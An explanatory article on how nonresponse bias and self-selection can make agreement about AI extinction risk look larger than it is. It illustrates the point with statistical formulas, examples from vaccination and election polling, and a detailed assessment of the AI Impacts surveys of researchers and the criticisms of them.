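# How missing skeptics distort apparent agreement about AI risk: nonresponse, silence and self-selection

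## Why a group can overestimate how much it agrees

A group can look more united than it is when members who hold one view are less likely than the rest to answer surveys, stay in arguments or speak in public. This matters in the debate about AI risk, the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, because participants often appeal to what most researchers think.

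Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. The other 600 are skeptics, meaning that they give the idea a low probability or reject the question altogether. A pollster writes to all 1,000, and 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the skeptics reply, which makes 120 worried respondents and 60 skeptics. The pollster correctly reports that 67% of respondents are worried, but only 40% of the field is. Skeptics make up 60% of the field but a third of the replies, and this can happen even when respondents answer honestly and the questions are fair.

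The worried were three times likelier to answer than the skeptics, and that multiple is the selection ratio. A bigger survey does nothing about it. If the pollster wrote to 10,000 people with the same habits, 1,800 would reply and 67% of them would be worried. The margin of sampling error would fall from about seven points to about two, around the same wrong number. What matters is who answers, as three versions of the survey of 1,000 show:

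| Who answers | Worried replies | Skeptical replies | Response rate | Share who look worried (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried 30%, skeptics 10% | 120 | 60 | 18% | 67% |
| Everyone 18% | 72 | 108 | 18% | 40% |
| Worried 10%, skeptics 30% | 40 | 180 | 22% | 18% |

The top two rows have the same response rate, but one of them contains no error. *Standard Definitions*, the reference manual of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains that a response rate alone cannot establish how much error nonresponse has caused, or whether it has caused any. In the bottom row, worried people are less likely to respond, so a skeptical majority of 60% appears to be 82%.

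Apparent consensus is the agreement visible among those who answer, post or forecast. It is a false consensus when it exceeds the agreement in the whole group, as in the top and bottom rows.

### What people believe, what they say and what others think they believe

"Most researchers are worried" can describe what researchers privately believe, what they say, or what others think they believe. In the first version of the survey, the private figure is 40% and the stated figure is 67%. The perceived figure depends on the audience, and someone who remembers only a headline about worried scientists may guess above 67%.

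A group's stated views can differ from its members' beliefs when people keep quiet, as 540 of the 600 skeptics did, or shade their answers. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. In what opinion researchers call a spiral of silence, people who think their view is losing ground speak less, which makes it look weaker still. Either pressure can also work against the worried side. In a discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled answering a 2020 survey of researchers who work on AI safety and long-term strategy. The commenter gave high probabilities, but uneasily, for fear of "making myself or the community seem a bit weird", and had also noticed giving uncharacteristically low probabilities in two conversations about how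 soon powerful AI would arrive. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that a worried person can feel pressure to give a lower number.

People can misjudge what their group thinks because some members are easier to hear than others. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes a 1972 study of Vassar College, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they really were. The study's author, Korte, attributed this to a vocal and conspicuous minority made up of the most liberal students and faculty. Careless reading of surveys has a similar effect, since readers can easily take "67% of respondents" to mean "67% of researchers". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contains a mild example. It describes points of consensus "among AI experts" using percentages of its sample, including the 77% who agreed that technical researchers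 should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Whether that figure holds for AI experts in general depends on who took the survey.

People also guess what others privately believe from their own views or from the few colleagues they know. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, tried to measure how accurate such guesses are among about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each respondent rated statements twice, once for "I think" and once for "I think the community believes". Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their peers did. However, the survey recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI risk debate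 takes place. If respondents expected AGI later than the field as a whole did, their guesses about the field might still have been right.

### Terms for the people a survey misses

The target population is everyone whose opinion the pollster wants to describe, and the sampling frame is the list of people the pollster invites. Reminders can't reach members of the population who are missing from the list. The US Census Bureau, whose glossary defines most of these terms, calls this problem "undercoverage".

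A pollster can also leave people out earlier, when choosing the population to survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer a survey over several rounds. The organizers defined experts by their knowledge of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Someone with two years at an AI lab would qualify, but a university researcher who had never worked on AI catastrophe because they thought it far-fetched probably would not. This rule is sensible for a study that ranks risks, but it means the 272 participants cannot represent AI researchers in general.

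The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on what the pollster counts as an invitation and as an answer. The Delphi organizers could track invitations in only two of their recruiting channels. They invited 826 people through those two, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They could not calculate a rate for participants who came through other channels.

Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person does not take the survey, and item nonresponse when someone takes it but skips a question. Their rates can differ greatly within one survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the lead researcher of a series of large surveys of AI researchers, reports that 15% of the people contacted took the 2023 edition, while on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Nearly all the distortion from nonresponse could therefore come from people who never started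 the survey.

Nonresponse bias is the difference between the respondents' average and the population's average caused by who did not answer. In the opening example, it is 27 percentage points. A short formula gives its exact size based on how many people are missing and how much their answers would have differed from the respondents' answers.

How well a pollster can correct for missing people depends on why they are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin classified the possible reasons in 1976, and Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the lost readings have nothing to do with the objects being weighed, so the data are missing completely at random. The same would be true of a survey if a mail server dropped every tenth invitation. The pollster would get fewer answers, but the average would be right except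 for chance.

Suppose instead that the scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, and someone has noted the surface each time. Such data are called missing at random, a confusing name for cases in which the chance of being missing depends only on recorded traits. Now suppose half of the 1,000 researchers are in region A, where 60% are worried, and half are in region B, where 20% are. In A, 30% of people reply, and in B, 10% do, whatever their opinion. Then 200 people reply and 100 of them are worried, which gives 50% instead of the true 40%. Because the pollster knows the regions are equally large, she can give each one half the weight, which brings the estimate back to 40%.

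Data are missing not at random when the chance of being missing depends on the unseen answer itself, even among people who are alike in every recorded trait. For example, a scale may fail more often under heavy objects. In Van Buuren's example from opinion research, people with weak opinions respond less often, so the missing may include the indifferent as well as the opposed. The opening case also belongs here if the worried answer three times as often within every region, age group and employer. The pollster then holds 120 worried replies and 60 skeptical ones, the same result as if 667 researchers were worried and everyone answered 18% of the time. To tell the two situations apart, the pollster needs information from outside the 180 replies, for instance from a second attempt to reach the people who did not reply.

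### The false consensus effect and pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists use a similar phrase for a different error. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, showed that people who make a choice tend to think it is more common than people who choose differently do. In one experiment, they asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed guessed, on average, that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 33%.

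The true figure was 60%, so the students who agreed were almost exactly right about the group. Ross and colleagues stress that the effect is relative, meaning that it lies in the difference between the two sets of guesses. This bias affects how individuals estimate agreement. A false consensus in survey data instead comes from who replied, and it would remain even if no reader had the bias.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view that each wrongly believes to be rare. Miller's standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Katz, who surveyed college students around 1930. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because those in favor believed they were outnumbered. Miller describes the false consensus effect as a correlation between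 people's own positions and their estimates of others, and pluralistic ignorance as a shared error in the average estimate. Both can occur together, as they did in the sandwich-board experiment. Each side guessed that its own choice was the more common one, but the average guess of all 80 students was about 50%, ten points too low.

Ross and colleagues propose that the false consensus effect arises partly because we mostly know people who share our background and outlook, so our acquaintances are a skewed sample of the population. A safety researcher whose colleagues all work on safety has, in effect, polled a group with hardly any skeptics.

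### Why the count matters for AI risk, and who may be missing

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A person's answer is informally called their p(doom). No one can check the answer against past cases, and experts who have thought about it at length disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It still treats such numbers as important inputs to policy.

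The spread is so wide that a few famous names can support almost any conclusion, which is one reason to survey many people. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, gives two more in the FAQ. If nobody who works on AI were worried, the public could take comfort from that, so it is worth checking. And governments that hurry or restrain a technology already rely on guesses about the future, so they may as well know what informed people guess. She treats the results as rough estimates. The case for surveys needs only a fairly accurate count, but selective silence can prevent even that.

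Self-selection can skew a survey of people who chose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer to an adapted version of the 2023 question was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The organizers attribute the difference partly to self-selection, but they also point to changed wording, a different population, a multiple-choice format and more than two years of rapid progress in AI, so the gap doesn't measure selection alone.

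Some people who don't respond to surveys are plainly skeptics. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in the early 2010s about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to take part. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025) printed his reply: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Other nonrespondents are probably more worried than average. AI Impacts found in 2023 that people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the sample as a whole, and that those who did respond gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The direction of the error therefore has to be established case by case.

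Some people's opinions about AI risk go unrecorded. Some people are never invited to take a survey, some ignore or refuse the invitation, and a few skip the questions they find silly. Doubters may give up on a long argument at an early step, which leaves only people who accepted that step to judge the later ones. People who expect disapproval may keep their view to themselves or soften it. On forums, people who find the subject absorbing write most of the posts. A forecasting panel on AI catastrophe consists of people willing to spend hours estimating its probability, which a skeptic like Hubert Dreyfus would not do.

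## How nonresponse biases a survey

A pollster usually knows how many people did not answer, but not what they would have said. The size of the error depends on both, and readers can use a few short formulas to work out how different the missing people's answers would have to be to overturn a result.

### Two ways to calculate the bias

Everyone in a population either answers or doesn't, so the population's mean is a weighted average of the two groups' means. In the example of 1,000 researchers, 18% answered and 66.7% of those were worried. Of the 820 who did not answer, 280 were worried, or 34.1%. The true share is therefore 0.18 × 66.7% + 0.82 × 34.1% = 40%. Subtracting that weighted average from the respondents' mean gives the bias:

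bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

In this example, the error is 0.82 × (0.667 − 0.341), or 27 percentage points. As the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) stresses, both the share of people missing and how much they differ from respondents matter. A survey that misses 82% of people has an error of less than two points if the missing differ from respondents by two points, while one that misses only 20% has an error of ten points if they differ by 50.

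The bias can also be calculated from people's habits. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives every member of the population a probability of answering if asked. People with high probabilities turn up more often among the replies, so the respondents' mean is roughly the sum of each person's probability times their answer, divided by the sum of the probabilities. Subtracting the population's mean leaves:

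bias ≈ covariance of response probability and opinion ÷ mean response probability

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If a worried researcher counts as 1 and a skeptic as 0, the product of response probability and opinion is 0.3 for each worried researcher and 0 for each skeptic, which averages 0.12 over the field. The product of the averages is 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.072 = 0.048. Dividing by the average response probability, 0.18, gives 27 points again.

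In this version of the formula, if busy people answer less often but are no more or less worried than others, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. The formula also covers surveys that anyone can join without an invitation, and Bethlehem uses it to compare their largest possible bias with that of invited surveys. For an invited survey with a 60% response rate, the bias can be at most 0.8 standard deviations of the answers. For a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults completed in 2006, the maximum is 8.6 standard deviations. On a yes/no question that would be an error of more than 100 points, which is impossible, so in practice the formula puts no limit on how wrong such a survey could be.

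### Why a large sample does not help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a related formula that uses who actually answered instead of probabilities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between opinion and having answered, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula follows from the covariance version because a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes/no variable such as "answered" is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term, √((1 − f)/f). The formula is exact whatever people's reasons for answering, provided the recorded answers are accurate. In the example, ρ is 0.255, the middle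 term is 2.13 and σ is 0.49, which multiply to 27 points.

The number of replies enters the formula only through f, their share of the population. To halve the middle term, the pollster would have to raise the response rate from 18% to 47% without changing ρ. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ very small, typically around 0.03 in a population of 1,000. Meng compares it to tasting a well-stirred soup, where one spoonful is enough however big the pot is.

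Meng also estimates the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as a biased one. It is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For the 180 replies this comes to 3.4, so the pollster would have done about as well by asking three researchers at random. If the field were ten times larger and f and ρ stayed the same, the 1,800 replies would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of three.

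Pollsters can rarely check such calculations because nobody knows the true answer. Vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults who had had a first dose by 17 points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by the polling company Ipsos by mail from a list of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

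Part of the Facebook survey's error came from underrepresenting people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had a vaccine dose. Even after weighting, their share of the sample was nearly 20 points too low. But the Census Bureau weighted its results by both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. This suggests that vaccinated people were easier to reach or more likely to answer than unvaccinated people of the same education and race.

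Later comparisons elsewhere found similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes two surveys in India. The one with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccine uptake by 37% on average, and the one with a median of 2,700 by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for adults under 60. Twenty-nine differed significantly from the official rate, and 24 of those were too high. However, seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 were too low, so errors on the same question can reverse direction within a few months.

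*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework leaves out sources of error other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The organizers of the Facebook survey had said that they designed it for comparisons across time, places and groups. This defense is weak for vaccination, because the errors of both large surveys grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May, so the surveys also exaggerated the trend. A better-founded caution, which both sides accept, is that ρ can change even when the way people enter the sample does not. If the field had 10,000 researchers and the pollster invited 1,000 at random, the same response habits would still produce a bias of 27 points, but ρ would be 0.07 instead of 0.26.

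Surveys can also be checked against election results. Meng used a large academic survey to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 between answering and voting for Donald Trump in 2016. At that correlation, replies from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for the 60,000 respondents to the survey's 2024 edition. The organizers had matched respondents to a representative set of American adults on traits such as gender and race, but the correlation was still −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22.

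Chooi then used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures for Trump, which cut the typical error in a state from 13 points to 5. He could do this only because the 2016 result was known. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about its own ρ, since everyone in it answered. Nobody has counted what all AI researchers think about extinction, so there is no known past error to use in correcting a survey of them.

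### From the observed share to the true share

The selection ratio, k, is easier to think about than ρ. In the example it is three whether the pollster invites the whole field or a tenth of it. Suppose a true share p of the field is worried and the worried are k times likelier to answer. For every p × k worried replies there will be 1 − p skeptical ones, so the share of respondents who are worried, s, is pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p). Solving for p gives:

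true share = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)k)

If s is two-thirds and k is 3, the formula gives 0.667 ÷ (0.667 + 1), or 40%. The table shows what different selection ratios would imply for three survey results. A ratio of ½ means that skeptics are twice as likely to answer as worried people.

| Share of respondents who are worried | True share if k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
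| 67% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 75% |

Suppose a share s of respondents are worried about AI risk, and worried people are k times as likely to respond as others. If s is more than half, the worried are also a majority of the field unless k is at least s ÷ (1 − s). That threshold is about 2 when 67% of respondents are worried and 9 when 90% are, so lopsided results are hard to explain by selection alone. But a 55% majority disappears if the worried are only 25% more likely to respond.

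The response rate limits how large k can be, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose 80% of the field answered and two-thirds of them were worried. Even if every missing person were a skeptic, k would be only 1.75 and a slim majority of the field would still be worried. With an 18% response rate and the same answers, k could be almost 15.

### Means and medians

Surveys about AI risk often ask for a probability and report the mean or median answer. Meng's formula applies to averages, and he describes extending it to other kinds of estimates as an open problem. The selection ratio can still show roughly how nonresponse shifts a median. Suppose that among 1,000 researchers, the 500 with the higher answers reply at a rate of 30% and the 500 with the lower answers at 10%. The pollster gets 150 high replies and 50 low ones, so the middle reply comes from a third of the way up the higher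 group, or about the 667th researcher counting from the lowest answer. The reported median is therefore about the 67th percentile of the field, and the size of the error depends on how much answers differ between the 50th and 67th percentiles.

Suppose 150 researchers would give a probability of 0.1%, 450 would say 2%, 300 would say 10% and 100 would say 60%. The 400 who would say 10% or more are the worried group.

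| Who answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 2% |
| Worried 30%, skeptics 10% | 15.5% | 10% |
| Everyone except the 100 who would say 60% | 4.4% | 2% |
| Everyone except the 150 who would say 0.1% | 11.6% | 2% |

The mean is sensitive to a few people with extreme views. Losing the most worried tenth of the field more than halves the mean, while the median does not change. But when one side of the debate is more likely to respond, the median can easily jump from one cluster of answers to the next, because people tend to give probabilities as round numbers. In the second row, the median rises fivefold, while the mean rises by a little more than half. The median therefore protects well against missing a few people with extreme views, but poorly against a general reluctance among skeptics to respond.

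### How much the response rate reveals

Evidence suggests that a survey's response rate is a poor guide to its nonresponse bias. The National Research Council cites a 2008 compilation by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva of 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias, which found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) drew the same conclusion from earlier work, including a 2006 review by Groves, and noted that the profession had nevertheless taught people to treat response rates as a mark of quality.

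The National Research Council describes a comparison between a five-day poll with a 25% response rate and a longer, more persistent one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. This is reassuring about the extra people whom persistence brought in, but less informative about the half of the sample that neither poll reached. A Belgian health survey with a respectable 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the census, which had a 96.5% response rate.

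Bias belongs to a particular question, so the same survey can be right about one thing and badly wrong about another. Pew Research Center reports that low response rates cause substantial bias on some topics, such as volunteering, but not on others, such as religious affiliation or which party people support. Its phone polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organization by about 16 points. (Chooi's results show that vote choice can still go wrong in an online sample, so a good record with one method may not carry over to another.)

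Volunteering is the most instructive case for AI risk. People who volunteer also answer surveys more often, and the National Research Council notes that this is true within demographic groups, so adjusting for age, sex or education does not remove the bias. As response rates fell, volunteers probably became increasingly overrepresented, which may explain why surveys did not show the decline in volunteering that other measures of civic life would suggest.

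Getting more replies can increase the bias. If a reminder to the 1,000 researchers raised the response rate among the worried from 30% to 60% but left it at 10% among the skeptics, the overall response rate would rise from 18% to 30%. The worried share of respondents would rise from 67% to 80%, even further from the true 40%.

### Why the same invitation attracts some people and repels others

Leverage-saliency theory, which Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) proposed in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, is the best-known account of when a person's opinion affects their decision to answer a survey. Each feature of a survey request pushes a person toward or away from taking part, and this "leverage" can differ from person to person. A feature's effect also depends on its "saliency", or how prominent the request makes it. The National Academies' *Studies of Welfare Populations*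 (2002) lists the topic and the sponsor among the features that matter, alongside personal concerns such as privacy. Groves and colleagues illustrated the theory with payments, which raised cooperation less among people who were probably already motivated by involvement in their community.

*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* uses the theory to predict that if the topic affects whether people take part, those who refuse will differ from those who accept on questions related to the topic. Interested people should respond more often, but offering payment should narrow the gap, because money also appeals to people who don't care about the topic.

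A survey can become biased without any change in its response rate. If a pollster rewrites an invitation to a survey on "the future of AI" to say that it is about human extinction, worried researchers may answer more often because they think the subject is important, and skeptics less often because they think it is silly. These changes can cancel out in the response rate but create a large error in a survey that had none.

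The sponsor's name could work in the same way. An organization known for its warnings about AI might put off skeptics who, like Hubert Dreyfus, expect loaded questions. If the sponsor were an AI company, worried people might stay away instead, especially those who work in the industry and doubt that their answers will remain private. These are predictions from the theory, and the size of either effect would have to be measured. The most practical remedy the theory suggests is to pay respondents. If payment raised the skeptics' response rate from 10% to 20% and left the worried group's rate unchanged, the pollster would have 120 replies from each side. The worried share would fall from 67% to 50%, which removes more than half of the error.

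## The AI Impacts surveys: who answered and who did not

Much of the argument about missing skeptics concerns the AI Impacts surveys, because they are the usual basis for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. AI Impacts already does much of what leverage-saliency theory recommends. Its invitations barely describe the topic, and it pays people who answer.

### Four surveys, three of them published

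Katja Grace has led four editions of the AI Impacts survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 edition went to a random half of the previous year's authors and received 738 replies. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to everyone it could find, and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports those results. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 survey.

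In all three published editions, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. The 2024 results still seem to be unpublished, so the newest figures describe opinion in October 2023. AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting question that depends on those results, was still open in late March 2026 because its creator was waiting for them.

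### How the 2023 survey reached people

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 authors who had published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question were 15% of those with working addresses and 13% of all the authors on the list.

The survey was open for less than two weeks. Everyone received an announcement, then an invitation, then at least four reminders. Based on a pilot, the team offered all respondents $50 for completing the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier editions, so recipients could find out more.

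### What the respondents said

Nearly everyone answered two questions about extinction or a similar outcome. For the first, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will one day exist. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question came later and was more direct, and each person received one of three versions at random.

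| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

On the first question, 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. On the other three, between 41% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%.

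Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the question about losing control got the higher median. AI Impacts randomly assigned different respondents to each question, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. The medians are therefore rough, even apart from any bias caused by nonresponse.

### Respondents compared with nonrespondents

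AI Impacts did not know the opinions of researchers who had not responded, so it used public data to look for nonresponse bias. It took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and guessed each person's gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD and type of employer. It then compared the response rates of groups defined by these traits with the base rate of 15%, and checked whether groups that responded less often also held different opinions.

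| Group | Response relative to the base rate | How its respondents' answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Median 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 57.8% overall |
| Asia | 84% | Median 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% for North America and Europe |

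Grace and colleagues say that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates the differences. The overall response rate includes industry researchers, so everyone else must have answered more than 1.6 times as often as they did. But most of these groups held much the same opinions as everyone else, so the gaps caused little bias. Women hold somewhat different views but make up only about a tenth of the field. If they had responded at the same rate as everyone else, their share of the replies would have risen by about three percentage points, which could hardly change the overall result. Asia is the clearest case of a group that differs in both response rate and opinions, and correcting for it would raise the estimates of risk.

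The results by seniority are a little less reassuring than the citation figures. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page on the AI Impacts wiki, gives the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. It was 54.4% among people with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with 20 or more. If veterans were less likely to reply, the survey overstated concern. The effect can't be large, though, because even a field of only 20-year veterans would have a median just under 5%.

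More fundamentally, the comparison can't detect data missing not at random, as would happen if skeptics were less likely to answer than worried people of the same age, employer, gender and region.

### The critics' case

Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called lilly argued that nonresponse could have seriously biased the results. Many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, lilly wrote, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. Because 85% of the people invited did not respond, nobody can rule out that this changed the result. Lilly added that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%, and that respondents were probably younger, worse paid and more likely to know about the earlier surveys.

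Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted researchers who had not taken part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the survey attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

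Mitchell also criticized the sampling frame, which left out the two main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers there often think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He called the extinction questions "baseless speculation" that did not specify how extinction would happen. His answers are still in the data, so the data include at least one person who strongly objects to the survey. Of the three, only Dietterich skipped the survey because of its content. Scientific American does not give a probability of extinction for any of them, but Dietterich comes close to being a skeptic who rejects the question.

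Other critics objected that the survey was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement that has also funded work on the dangers of AI. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to raise about $100,000 for payments that reduce nonresponse bias if the aim were to create that bias. Her reply is persuasive about motive, but it doesn't settle whether the team's known connections discouraged some researchers from responding.

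### Grace's replies

Grace answered many of these criticisms in the forum discussion and more fully in the AI Impacts FAQ. The case for large bias depends on several claims all being true, and her replies are more convincing against some of them than others.

Grace asked lilly where the view that most AI researchers are not worried came from, and why its source was less biased than a survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the opinions of friends and colleagues. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the discussion and said that the survey fit his own impressions of academic opinion. Both impressions come from people's own acquaintances, so Grace is right that neither should outweigh 2,778 replies. The critics haven't shown that the researchers who didn't respond are skeptical, but Grace's question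 doesn't rule it out.

**Skeptics may have known what the survey was about.** The invitation was vague, so most recipients probably didn't know the survey would ask about extinction unless they recognized Grace's name, remembered an earlier edition or followed the links. Grace notes that the linked pages do not feature extinction prominently, and that the 2016 edition produced the same 5% median when AI Impacts was almost unknown. She also argues that recognition would be strongest among people educated in the United States, but the median was at least 5% in every region she checked.

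This is good evidence that the result was not entirely due to people recognizing the survey. But at least one prominent critic, Dietterich, did recognize it, since he compared its questions with those of "previous years". Grace and colleagues concede that recognition is increasingly likely, because the earlier editions attracted a lot of attention and many researchers have taken them.

**The sponsor's name may have put skeptics off.** In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. Before reminders, each combination got a response rate of 8–9%. She describes the test as informal because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. Even a careful test would have had to compare the answers people gave under each combination,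 since a sponsor's name can bias a survey without changing its response rate.

Skeptics who quit or skipped questions after seeing them probably did not change the median risk estimates. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and they answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even the most-skipped question, about when AI could replace AI researchers, had a 90% response rate. Respondents had to answer the question about extremely bad outcomes to continue. Grace works out a worst case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and both are still 5%.

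Grace's argument is weaker for people who opened the survey and left without answering anything, who she says were about 15% of those who looked at the questions. They could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If the 2,778 respondents are the other 85%, about 490 people looked and left. Suppose all 490 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. The share giving it at least 5% would drop from 57.8% to 49.1% of those who looked, and the median would fall below 5%. That worst case is very unlikely, since many of the 490 must have left because they were busy or before they reached the third page. But the group is large enough to matter, and Grace doesn't account for this when she describes the possible bias as small.

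Keen safety researchers cannot account for the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, however overrepresented they were. Grace thinks AI safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, and says a handful of people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But when the survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would leave 53% of the other respondents at or above that level.

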